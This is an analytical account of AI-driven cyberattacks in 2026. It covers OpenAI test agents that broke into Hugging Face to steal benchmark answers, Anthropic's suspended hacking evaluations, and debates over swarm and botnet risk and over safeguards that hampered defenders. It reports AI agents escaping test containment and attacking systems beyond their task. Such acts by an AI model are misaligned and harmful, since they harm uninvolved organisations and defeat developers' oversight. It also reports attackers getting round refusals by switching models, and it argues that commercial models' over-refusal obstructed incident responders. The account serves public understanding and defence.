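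It is harder to say how much of this growth came from fear of AI attackers. CrowdStrike had already reported accelerating growth a year earlier, when revenue rose by 22% and its finance chief credited demand driven by AI. Some of the later growth may have come from customers who had held back from buying after the faulty update of 2024. George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, said customers were replacing several products with CrowdStrike's, a change they might have made anyway to save money.

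Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for controlling companies' own AI agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue soon after the quarter ended, Kurtz said in remarks published by 24/7 Wall St. That was quick for a product in its first year, but it was less than 2% of the company's $6.26 billion total. Most of CrowdStrike's recurring revenue still came from older kinds of protection. Growth at Cato, whose chief executive had given one of the loudest warnings, had hardly changed by July.

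CrowdStrike's results are strong evidence against the idea that AI would quickly take business from every security vendor. They are weaker evidence about companies that check code, which compete directly with Anthropic's product. Vendors often sell subscriptions that last several years, so customers who plan to switch to an AI developer may not have left yet.

On the day it published those results, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion. It presumably did not expect AI models to make Zscaler's products worthless. But it is paying entirely in its own shares, whose price had more than doubled that year, so Zscaler's shareholders will bear part of the loss if AI developers become serious rivals. Regulators still have to approve the deal.

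## The Hugging Face breach and the dispute over it, July to September 2026

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. They were trying to steal the answers to their test, ExploitGym, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and announced it on 16 July. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had done it.

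Other developers had similar trouble. By the end of July, Anthropic had suspended its hacking tests because Claude had got into real companies' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* (2026). Anthropic resumed the tests under new rules and partly blamed misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (Kobie, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, 2026).

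### An attack without a human attacker

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called the breach "possibly the first of its kind". At the Black Hat security conference in August, Eric Wallace of OpenAI called it a "watershed moment" and said that "AI orchestrated, fully automated offensive attacks are real now", according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). Kramer had used almost the same phrase about Mythos in the spring, before there was such an attack to cite.

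The claim to be first depends on what "autonomous" means. OpenAI had given the models a goal and a great deal of computing power, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. But no person chose the targets or approved the important steps in July, as someone had in the 2025 espionage campaign. The breach is therefore much better evidence than that campaign for Kramer's forecast that agents would take over the work of human operators. It also took place on a real company's network, where people noticed it, whereas most of the spring's tests had used undefended networks.

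The breach also weakens Evan Peña's argument that models lack a human hacker's sense of what is worth stealing, because these models inferred that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test. It doesn't refute him, because the test had already defined what was valuable, while a thief looking through an unfamiliar company's files has to judge that alone.

One successful attack is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. OpenAI said the models had used a "substantial amount" of computing power just to reach the internet. Kahn and Forlini reported that the unreleased model had also escaped from its test environment on other occasions, without breaking into another company. The attack on an outside company may therefore have been unusual.

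### The case for old lessons

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a short note from the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center, advised readers to keep the breach in proportion. It said the attack had combined exposed credentials with zero-days, which any experienced defender would recognise, and that the new element was an agent putting the steps together without supervision.

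Most of the advice to organisations would have been just as sensible before AI agents existed. The recommendations included isolating any system that runs untrusted code, giving each program only the access it needs, issuing credentials that soon expire, and watching for software accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". Blocking ordinary web access may not be enough to isolate an agent. Earlier in 2026 the security company Check Point showed that data could still leave a ChatGPT environment that appeared to have no internet connection. OpenAI fixed that weakness in February, and nobody is known to have abused it.

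This is good advice, and it would have made the July attack harder. But OpenAI failed to follow it, even though the company employs specialists in both AI and security, knew it was testing dangerous abilities, and had built an isolated environment for the tests. A hospital that installs an agent to sort its appointments will probably take fewer precautions. Isolation and careful handling of credentials also don't repair a zero-day, although they can limit what an intruder reaches through one.

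The note also pointed out that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. Those results came from models released before GPT-5.6 Sol, so they probably understate what OpenAI's agents could do in July.

SANS Internet Storm Center was also suspicious of OpenAI's motives. It argued that a company announcing that its model has escaped and hacked a partner is also advertising the model, so readers should treat the story as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison dismissed such suspicions. He counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the breach and told doubters that their theory now required Hugging Face to be part of the conspiracy.

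Willison's argument is stronger. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous agent, and reported it to the police, before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI also had to admit that its containment and monitoring had fallen behind the abilities it was testing (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*), which it is unlikely to have invented for publicity. Suspicion was still a reasonable first reaction, particularly to OpenAI's account of why the models had behaved as they did, which Hugging Face could not check from its side.

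Other companies saw a commercial opportunity at once. Shaul Eyal, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told investors the day after OpenAI's announcement that the incident "increases cybersecurity demand". Chris Cagnazzi of Presidio, which sells and installs other companies' technology, told Alspach that it was "extremely scary" and created "a tremendous amount of opportunity".

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

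To find out what the intruders had done, Hugging Face's staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial AI models, which meant sending them large quantities of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models.

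Willison thought this was the best evidence yet that unequal access to capable models harms defenders. The attacking agents had few restrictions, while their victim could not use the leading American models to investigate them. He had a milder version of the same problem when Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, would not proofread his draft post about the breach and switched him to a weaker model instead. He blamed some of this caution on the US government's threats to restrict exports of the strongest models, and thought that rules meant to make people safer might be "having the opposite effect".

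He was right about the harm to defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the attack, and vetting is of little use to a company that suddenly needs the model. Hugging Face could at least run a large open-weight model itself, but the hospital couldn't and would depend on its security supplier having one ready.

The breach is weaker evidence about how well safeguards stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately turned its own down. A criminal using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have faced restrictions much like those that frustrated Hugging Face. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's normal safeguards had blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5. Judging whether the safeguards do more harm than good would require figures for both the attacks they prevent or weaken and the investigations they delay, and nobody has published both.

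Jacob Klein of Anthropic said that in a number of cases, people stopped by Claude's safeguards had moved to open-source models (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). This supports Willison's case but doesn't settle it. If the open-weight models are several months behind, attackers who switch to them lose some capability, as Hugging Face did.

Kahn and Forlini said GLM-5.2 carried out Hugging Face's defence. But Hugging Face's own statement was about analysing the logs, so the refusals probably slowed its investigation more than they endangered its systems. Delangue wanted "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", a natural position for someone whose company distributes open models. His position is also close to OpenAI's argument against Project Glasswing in April.

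SANS Internet Storm Center advised organisations to test their commercial models on real malicious files before an emergency, and to keep an open-weight model available in case the commercial ones refuse. Running a model locally also keeps the evidence, which may include stolen passwords, on the organisation's own systems.

### Kramer turns to the agents inside

In the spring, Shlomo Kramer had warned about outside attackers. By 7 August he was more worried about the agents that companies were themselves installing. His Fortune essay, *The Hugging Face incident exposes the wrong AI security debate* (Kramer, 2026), compared these agents to disloyal employees. A human insider usually takes days or weeks to do damage and leaves a pattern that colleagues can notice, but an agent can take thousands of actions before the security team realises something is wrong.

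The Hugging Face log fits this description. If its 17,000 events were spread evenly over a 48-hour weekend, they came at about six a minute, day and night. No person could keep that up by hand, but a monitoring program could easily read events at that rate.

But the Hugging Face breach is a strange example of an insider threat, because the agents were insiders only at OpenAI, where they were supposed to stay within a test. At Hugging Face they were outsiders, much like the automated intruders in Kramer's spring warning. The breach therefore supports both of his warnings and does not suggest that the outside danger had become less important.

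Kramer wanted security companies to control the agents. He wrote that the risk could not be left "only for model providers to solve", which few people would dispute. But he went much further, saying he did not expect model companies "to provide cyber protection for the models they build". He argued that the people who build a product are rarely the best people to secure it. OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents supports his argument.

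A model's developer, unlike a security company, can train the model not to attack other people's systems, make it refuse dangerous requests, and shut it down if it runs on the developer's own computers. A security company can restrict what an agent reaches and monitor what it does, but it can't change how the agent is inclined to behave. Any sensible arrangement needs both, and the companies that use agents must also decide what to give them access to. Hugging Face, which isn't a security vendor, found and contained the intruders.

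The division of labour that Kramer proposed suited Cato Networks well, because it left no room for the AI developers whom investors saw as rivals to security vendors. The essay came four days after Cato launched Agentic Threat Prevention. According to Fortune's accompanying note, Kramer also sits on the boards of the security software companies Aqua Security and Exabeam and the cyber insurer At-Bay. Cato could hope to benefit both from his argument in March that old-fashioned separate devices could not stop an AI attacker and from his argument in August that customers should buy security designed for agents, "not adapted from tools designed for a different problem".

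He had also changed his emphasis on China. In the spring he had told CNN that Chinese open-source models would follow the American ones within months. Now he called the argument over American and Chinese models, or closed and open ones, a distraction, and urged developers, security companies and governments to cooperate. The breach partly supported his view, since American closed models did the damage and a Chinese open one helped to clear it up. But the distinction still matters during an attack, because OpenAI could stop its own agents, while Z.ai could not stop a criminal's private copy of GLM-5.2.

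### The open letter of 27 August

Cooperation was also the theme of an open letter about AI and cyberattacks three weeks later. Its more than 100 signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The signatories warned that AI might soon help attackers target organisations ranging from hospitals to technology companies, and that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

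Anthropic had made the same argument for Project Glasswing in April, but it was more striking in August because competitors had signed it together. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because these companies build the models they were warning about and several sell tools to defend against those models.

The British estimate from July, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind, gives a rough idea of how long the window might be. If that gap held, anyone could run a model as capable as the best public ones of late August sometime between the end of December 2026 and the end of March 2027. The developers could lengthen the window a little by holding back new models, but they can't control how quickly Chinese companies improve theirs.

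### Amodei's botnet

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do. He described OpenAI's agents as a swarm that had attacked targets unrelated to its task, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group.

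The breach had done little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a large group of hijacked machines under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm could do if developers made one more capable without making it better behaved, not a prediction that the internet will fall. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported the essay on the day it appeared, under a summary that left out the condition and said only that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now". Counting from 12 September, the forecast period runs from March to September 2027, so nobody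 can yet say that Amodei was wrong.

Amodei's starting point is solid. The agents did attack a company that nobody had told them to attack, and other developers had similar, if less serious, incidents. It is also fair to assume that later models will be more capable. It is more doubtful that they will be just as misaligned, because OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their testing after the summer, but his argument requires only one developer to fail. The main difficulty is the last step, from breaking into one company to controlling the internet.

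Ciaran Martin disputed that step. He founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, ran it until 2020 and now teaches at Oxford. Martin wrote that Amodei's claim was "not a credible warning" because it did not explain how the attack would work or how the botnet would survive and escape law enforcement. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Martin also objected to executives who treat rogue AI as inevitable and issue dire warnings while disclosing little.

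In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, Martin (2025) recalled earlier warnings about cyberattacks, including a 2010 cover of The Economist that showed a city under attack and American defence secretary Leon Panetta's talk of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". The predicted global catastrophes had not happened. That record is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it can't settle whether the 2026 warnings were right, because the earlier forecasters were not writing about agents that could break into a company by themselves.

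His demand for a mechanism is stronger. Amodei could reasonably refuse to publish instructions for attacking the internet, but he could still have said how many machines he had in mind, what the swarm could make them do, and how long it would have to control them. Without those details, defenders don't know what to prepare for, and it will be hard to judge the forecast in September 2027.

Persistence is a particular problem for Amodei's argument, because the one real case he relied on ended quickly, when Hugging Face noticed the intruders and removed them. A swarm spread over millions of machines would be much harder to remove, but it would also be much easier to notice, and every network operator and government would have a reason to fight it.

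Martin's own interests don't obviously explain his view. An older Computer Weekly profile lists posts with the security company CyberCX, the investment firm Paladin Capital and the SANS Institute, among others, and such organisations tend to do better when people are frightened.

### The machines a swarm would need

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work on information security at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist almost entirely in data centres. He saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild.

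That is a good answer to Coxon. A model of this kind cannot hide on a few thousand home computers. "Zero" may be too strong, because a model could run in another data centre, but there are few of those and their owners would probably notice the cost.

Tait's point is a weaker answer to Amodei, who was writing about a botnet. The hijacked machines in a botnet need to run only a small program that takes orders. The model giving the orders could stay in its data centre, as OpenAI's models did while they were attacking Hugging Face. Tait's point still matters because it means somebody owns the computers the swarm is running on and can switch them off.

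Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute applied the same idea to botnets in general. He told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little to run, while a swarm of AI agents constantly needs models and computing power. A company that provides a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off. Attackers with an open-weight model avoid that control but have to pay for their own computing power. Lee said, "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet."

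The British tests allow a rough estimate of how much the cost of computing limits attackers. A full-length simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, attacking a million separate networks once each would cost $46 million, and many of the attacks would fail. Few criminals could afford this, though a government could. Breaking into a handful of companies whose software is widely used would be far cheaper, so the cost of computing would offer much less protection against that approach.

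Lee's leash also works only if whoever holds it is watching. OpenAI was paying for every step its agents took in July, and it did detect the attack, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI made contact. A swarm could also leave ordinary malware on the machines it broke into, and that malware would keep running after someone switched off the model.

### Serious damage without a takeover

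Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat research at the security vendor SentinelOne, thought the summer's incidents should be taken seriously, but he was annoyed that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He told Johnson that the arguments went from AI hacking everything to AI controlling everything to AI killing everyone, and that these steps did not make sense.

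Amodei's botnet claim does not go as far as the last step, so part of this criticism does not apply to it, but the gap between hacking machines and controlling them is still a problem for his claim. Someone who breaks into a machine can use it until the owner disconnects it, wipes it or installs a patch. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify also pointed out to Sabin that the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies, and a flaw in one kind of machine may not exist in another. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

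Some security professionals defended a more limited version of the claim. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, which sells protection against online impersonation, said that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" if they compromised a few widely used software suppliers. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update is a partial precedent, since it did serious harm even though it involved no attacker and crashed only a very small share of the computers on the internet.

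The estimate of damage is therefore much easier to believe than the takeover, and Amodei would have been harder to dismiss if he had left the takeover out. Later in the year, Britain's current cyber officials expected AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*. Their forecast covers a longer period than Amodei's and describes a far smaller event.

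Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side. SentinelOne, iVerify and Doppel all sell security products, and people at these companies disagreed with one another. Anthropic's interest is more complicated, because in asking all developers to slow down it is also asking to slow down itself. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused the company of hype and of seeking rules that suited it. But he also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the essay *Frontier Overhangs*, technology analyst Thompson (2026) allowed that the proposal might be sincere but observed that a pause would be strategically useful to the leading developers anyway.

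Amodei and his critics disagreed more about the threat than about how to respond to it. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, told Johnson that developers should monitor their agents, limit what they can reach and accept some loss of capability and speed. Amodei wanted developers to take the time to do much the same, but he did not propose that they stop training models. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments too.

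Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises and report incidents. Martin had complained that executives were asking for trust while disclosing little, and evaluators who are free to publish their findings would partly address that complaint.

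## AI agents in real attacks, May to December 2026

Criminals and spies were already using AI agents against real organisations while Amodei and Martin were disagreeing about what a swarm of agents might one day do. Google's public assessments changed quickly. On 28 April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google had not yet widely seen mass attacks that agents ran by themselves. In September the company still had not observed an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. On 16 November Google declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

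In the cases investigators have described most fully, a person usually chose the target or the goal, and the attackers got in through familiar weaknesses. The agents mainly made the attacks faster and cheaper.

### A zero-day exploit made with AI

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), the company's team for tracking attackers, reported that it had for the first time found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the criminals had been planning a large attack, which Google thought it might have prevented by finding the exploit first.

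The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computers, which Google did not name. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes it as a logic error that would let an intruder skip the second login check. In March, Alex Stamos had expected AI to produce sophisticated exploits on demand within six months to a year, and he was thinking of exploits that defeat the protections in modern processors. The May exploit came earlier than he forecast, but it was probably easier to write, because a logic error can let an attacker in without defeating those protections.

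HotHardware concluded that AI had drastically shortened the time between finding a flaw and using it in an attack. One exploit is weak evidence for that without a figure for how long the same criminals used to take.

Google's later counts are more useful. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google recorded 22 zero-days under attack in August. The monthly rate had been 11 earlier in 2026 and had averaged eight in 2025. Kramer had predicted a "tsunami" of zero-days, and the August count was nearly three times the 2025 average. But a single month can be unusual, and the count does not separate exploits made with AI from the rest. Some attackers may also have been using up exploits they had saved, before software makers could find and fix the flaws with their own AI searches.

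### An agent that picked its own targets

In July, Palo Alto Networks' research and incident-response arm, Unit 42, described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking hacker who had given much of the work to an agent. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) reports that researchers recovered a full log of one session. After one request from the hacker, the agent listed possible targets, judged how vulnerable they were and launched exploits. It gave up on one product after finding only 84 copies online and estimating that it could exploit none of them, then looked for products with more users.

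The hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, some by hand and some through the agent. IT Brew reported that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. That is less than 1% of the targets, though there may have been more successes. In the recovered session, ordinary secure settings stopped the agent. A human intruder who failed that often would probably give up, but an agent's owner loses very little from a failed attempt.

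The log is also relevant to Evan Peña's doubt that models can identify what is worth stealing. This agent chose its targets without help, but it based its choices on how many machines it might get into rather than what was on them.

The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Western AI services had refused to carry out attacks, according to OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The hacker still used Claude Code for harmless-looking jobs, such as testing connections. The refusals therefore inconvenienced the hacker somewhat and perhaps limited what the hacker could do, but did not stop the campaign. Jacob Klein of Anthropic had described people switching to open models in the same way after Claude's safeguards blocked them.

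### Ten hours inside one company

The attacker did much better in a ransom case that Unit 42 published on 2 September. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes how one person got into a company's network and left the work to several agents, each dealing with a different layer of the defences. The agents mapped the network, took source code and administrators' credentials, and obtained the keys to the company's cloud AI service. The attack took less than ten hours. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the victim's security, listing dozens of weaknesses that the attack had used.

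Cruz and colleagues estimated that several teams of human testers would normally need about two weeks to do as much work. Two working weeks are 80 hours, so the agents were roughly eight times faster, not counting the extra people. Of the real attacks, this one comes closest to the comparison CNN made in the spring, though several teams are far fewer people than "hundreds of human hackers", and nobody timed human testers on this network.

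Part of the evidence for AI came from the attacker, who told Unit 42 about the agents while negotiating the ransom and had good reason to sound formidable. But the investigators also found parallel requests to several AI models, notes that agents had passed to one another, and scripts that looked machine-written. They found no new zero-day and no exceptional skill. The attacker also tried to plant a backdoor, but an ordinary control on changes to the company's code blocked it, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*.

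Other attacks that year were faster still. Security Magazine described one in which the intruders copied a database less than an hour after first breaking in. In September Google reported that criminals had hijacked an organisation's cloud account, installed a team of agents there and carried out a mass attack in six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that criminals would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

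In both the ransom case and the six-hour attack, the criminals ran AI on someone else's computing power. Rob T. Lee had argued that the cost of computing limits any swarm of agents. That limit is weaker if victims pay the bill, although the cloud company can still cut off a hijacked account once it notices.

Attackers who do pay may not pay much. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50 in total. Breaking into a website usually achieves much less than taking over a company's network, so the figure does not show that attacks like the September ransom case are as cheap.

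### People in charge, agents at work

Unit 42 published two larger studies in November. The first, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), covers 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access or retrieved data at ten of them. People still chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied earlier research, and could step in at any time, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). An adapted open-source program for security testing then carried out the tasks and recorded what it did. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

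At one victim, a semiconductor company, the attackers created administrator accounts on a live production system. At another, an American teachers' union, they reached more than a million member records, though Unit 42 could not confirm that they had copied them all. At a third, a body that sets industry standards, they overwrote a document in a ballot that was still open. They relied on basic failings such as weak or default passwords. Unit 42 thought one person or a small group was responsible. It had moderate confidence that the purpose was to gather intelligence for China, but no proof that the Chinese government was involved.

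The second study, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), appeared on 24 November and covers more than ten campaigns between July and September. The victims included governments, manufacturers and schools. In each campaign, human attackers broke in through a flawed web application, then handed the intrusion to an agent and told it what to look for. The agents used familiar tools, tried other approaches when one failed, and moved between different kinds of system without difficulty.

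*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds with a person at the keyboard and 1.4 seconds with an agent, about 17 times shorter. The agents did not necessarily achieve their goals 17 times faster, because an agent may need more commands than an expert and may waste many of them. One agent issued about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, an average of about one every ten seconds, which suggests it worked in bursts with pauses between them.

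In one campaign, an agent that had reached a company's cloud storage went straight for payment and financial data. This is weak evidence against Peña's view, because operators sometimes told their agents to go after payment systems, and the words "payment" and "financial" are obvious clues.

Anyone who looked could easily spot the agents. They put headings in their commands, and in more than half of the campaigns they left notes in their scripts explaining what they were doing and why. Defenders can search for these traces, and for commands that arrive faster than anyone can type. Attackers could presumably tell their agents to stop leaving notes, so this advantage may not last. Slowing the agents down would also make them harder to notice, but the attackers would lose some of the speed they wanted.

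### Google's report on a system that ran without a person

Google based its 16 November declaration mainly on its analysts' discovery of a server that attackers had left open to the internet. The server held a system of several agents connected to several AI models. The system watched popular web software for new patches, worked out which flaw each patch repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it at machines that did not yet have the patch. Stamos had forecast attacks of this kind in March. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the server also held data stolen from victims, but that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had breached.

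Otto called it the first cyberattack that AI had run with no person involved at any stage. Google made the narrower claim that attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time". Finding and exploiting a flaw gets an intruder into a system, but choosing victims and making use of what those victims have are separate jobs. The stolen data suggested that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person may well have had preferences about whom to attack. The server also held separate scripts for later stages of an intrusion, and a comment in the system's settings called it a "pilot". OpenAI's agents had gone further at Hugging Face in July, although no criminal was directing them.

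Google identified the attackers as Russian speakers because the comments in their files were in Russian, but it did not name a group or a state. That caution makes sense, since comments are easy to fake.

Attacks of this kind depend on somebody being slow to install a patch. Hultquist said attackers were mostly going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". An organisation that patched within hours would have been safe from many of these attacks, but very few can, and even CISA's strictest deadline allows three days.

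According to the same report, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, patched two flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. These fakes waste defenders' time as well as attackers', because somebody has to find out which exploits are dangerous.

Google also saw attackers using several open-source security-testing programs. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of them had become common enough for the FBI to issue an alert on 13 November. The FBI said attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other fields. Google found that such programs sacrificed stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence, but expected them to become stealthier as the models improved. Google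 also had evidence that a group linked to China was building its own system, probably for spying.

### Three servers in Japan

The security company TrendAI found three attackers who relied on AI to very different degrees. All three had left their servers exposed, so TrendAI could read their target lists, logs and command histories. The Hacker News (2026) summarised the results on 27 October.

On the first server, a platform with 44 agents ran the whole process, from looking for weaknesses to writing a report on each target. In a short period in October, it probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. On the second server, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan it and build tools. That attacker stole land records, business records, credentials and email over 24 days in August and September. The third attacker was experienced, ran at least six campaigns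 between January and October, and apparently used AI only to write tools and scripts.

The most automated operation was not clearly the most harmful. TrendAI said it had targeted 19 organisations with checks for weaknesses, whereas the attack led by a person ended in a confirmed theft. The automated platform may have achieved more than its files showed, and it had been active only briefly. A count of "AI attacks" that treated these three cases alike would hide how much they differed in automation and confirmed harm.

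TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce but that the work was still "looking for unlocked doors". Reed Albergotti had made nearly the same point in the spring with his bicycle analogy. He expected only slightly more thefts, whereas TrendAI's researchers emphasized how many doors an attacker can now try at once.

### Official warnings in November

In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents. The agents breached the victims' systems in four of them. Three attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and drinking water suppliers, and two of these succeeded without causing major disruption. The agency did not name the victims or the attackers, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure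 Operators* (2026).

Four out of five attacks in the Swiss figures succeeded, compared with Unit 42's three confirmed successes in more than 460 attempts. But the Swiss organisations came forward voluntarily. A company that finds an intruder has a strong reason to call the authorities, while one whose firewall blocked an agent may never know about the attempt. The Swiss figures therefore show that agents can get into critical infrastructure, but not how often they fail.

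Italian and British officials described similar attacks that week. The Italian response team had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours. Each action looked like normal traffic, so defenders had to detect the attacks from the timing and order of events, which is harder than finding the notes in Unit 42's cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, some of which had caused downtime on internet-facing services. It blamed familiar weaknesses such as missing login checks and passwords that programmers had left in their code.

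*AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a warning from CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, about unauthorised payments at financial companies and at firms that process payments for government schemes and suppliers. The attackers changed business records or approvals, and the victims' own systems then made the payments. These set off no alarms because each one looked legitimate. CERT-In did not identify the attackers or give a total. Another Indian agency put the losses at several crore rupees (one crore is ten million).

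It is unclear how much of this the agents did. CERT-In called the attacks AI-assisted, but listed the agents it found in Indian networks as a separate finding. In another advisory, it said agents had cut the time from break-in to damage in a campaign against Indian companies "from days to a few hours". Changing the right approval takes some understanding of how a company works, the kind of knowledge Peña thought models lacked. If agents did this unaided, it would be the best evidence so far against his view, but CERT-In did not say they did.

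### What 289 reports can show

The security writer Daniel Miessler has tried to collect all such cases. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 published reports of attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 that used or probably used AI. There were five in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. The list grades each report by the strength of its evidence.

| Grade | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Reports |
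|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has direct evidence, such as usage records or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from what the attackers left behind, such as code that looks machine-written | 110 |
| Suspected | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim | 33 |

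The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, not how much the AI did or whether the attack worked. A confirmed case may involve only a spy asking a chatbot for help with research. The list also includes frauds that used cloned voices and fake video calls, which have little to do with Kramer's agentic attackers.

A separate label records how much of the attack the AI carried out. In 197 cases the AI assisted a person, in 67 it was semi-autonomous, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. The last two groups together made up none of the reports from 2024, 16% of those from 2025 (13 of 80) and 45% of those from 2026 (79 of 177). This rise fits what Google and Unit 42 saw.

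The number of reports is a much poorer guide to the number of attacks. Suppose attackers carried out 1,000 attacks with AI in each of two years, and investigators wrote up 8% of them in the first year and 18% in the second. Reports would rise from 80 to 180 although the number of attacks had not changed. The spring warnings gave investigators good reason to look harder for AI and gave the press good reason to write about it. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 has said the demand for stories about AI makes such attacks look more common in the media than they are. That demand could also inflate the share of autonomous cases among the reports, since those make the best stories.

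The list also undercounts attacks in other ways. One entry can represent a campaign with a hundred victims. Several of the best-documented attackers were discovered only because they left a server open, so more careful ones are probably missing. EconoTimes reported that a Japanese-led investigation had flagged about 1,000 servers as suspected equipment for AI attacks, far more than anyone has described publicly. Of the 289 cases, 201 rest on a single independent publisher and only 57 on two or more.

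*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also tracks 154 open-source programs that let AI agents carry out attacks or security tests. Fourteen have turned up in real attacks, by 26 groups, and seven have links to confirmed breaches. Most of the programs have no known criminal use. Switzerland's agency found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but that increase doesn't show that attacks also increased.

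### Chinese models catch up

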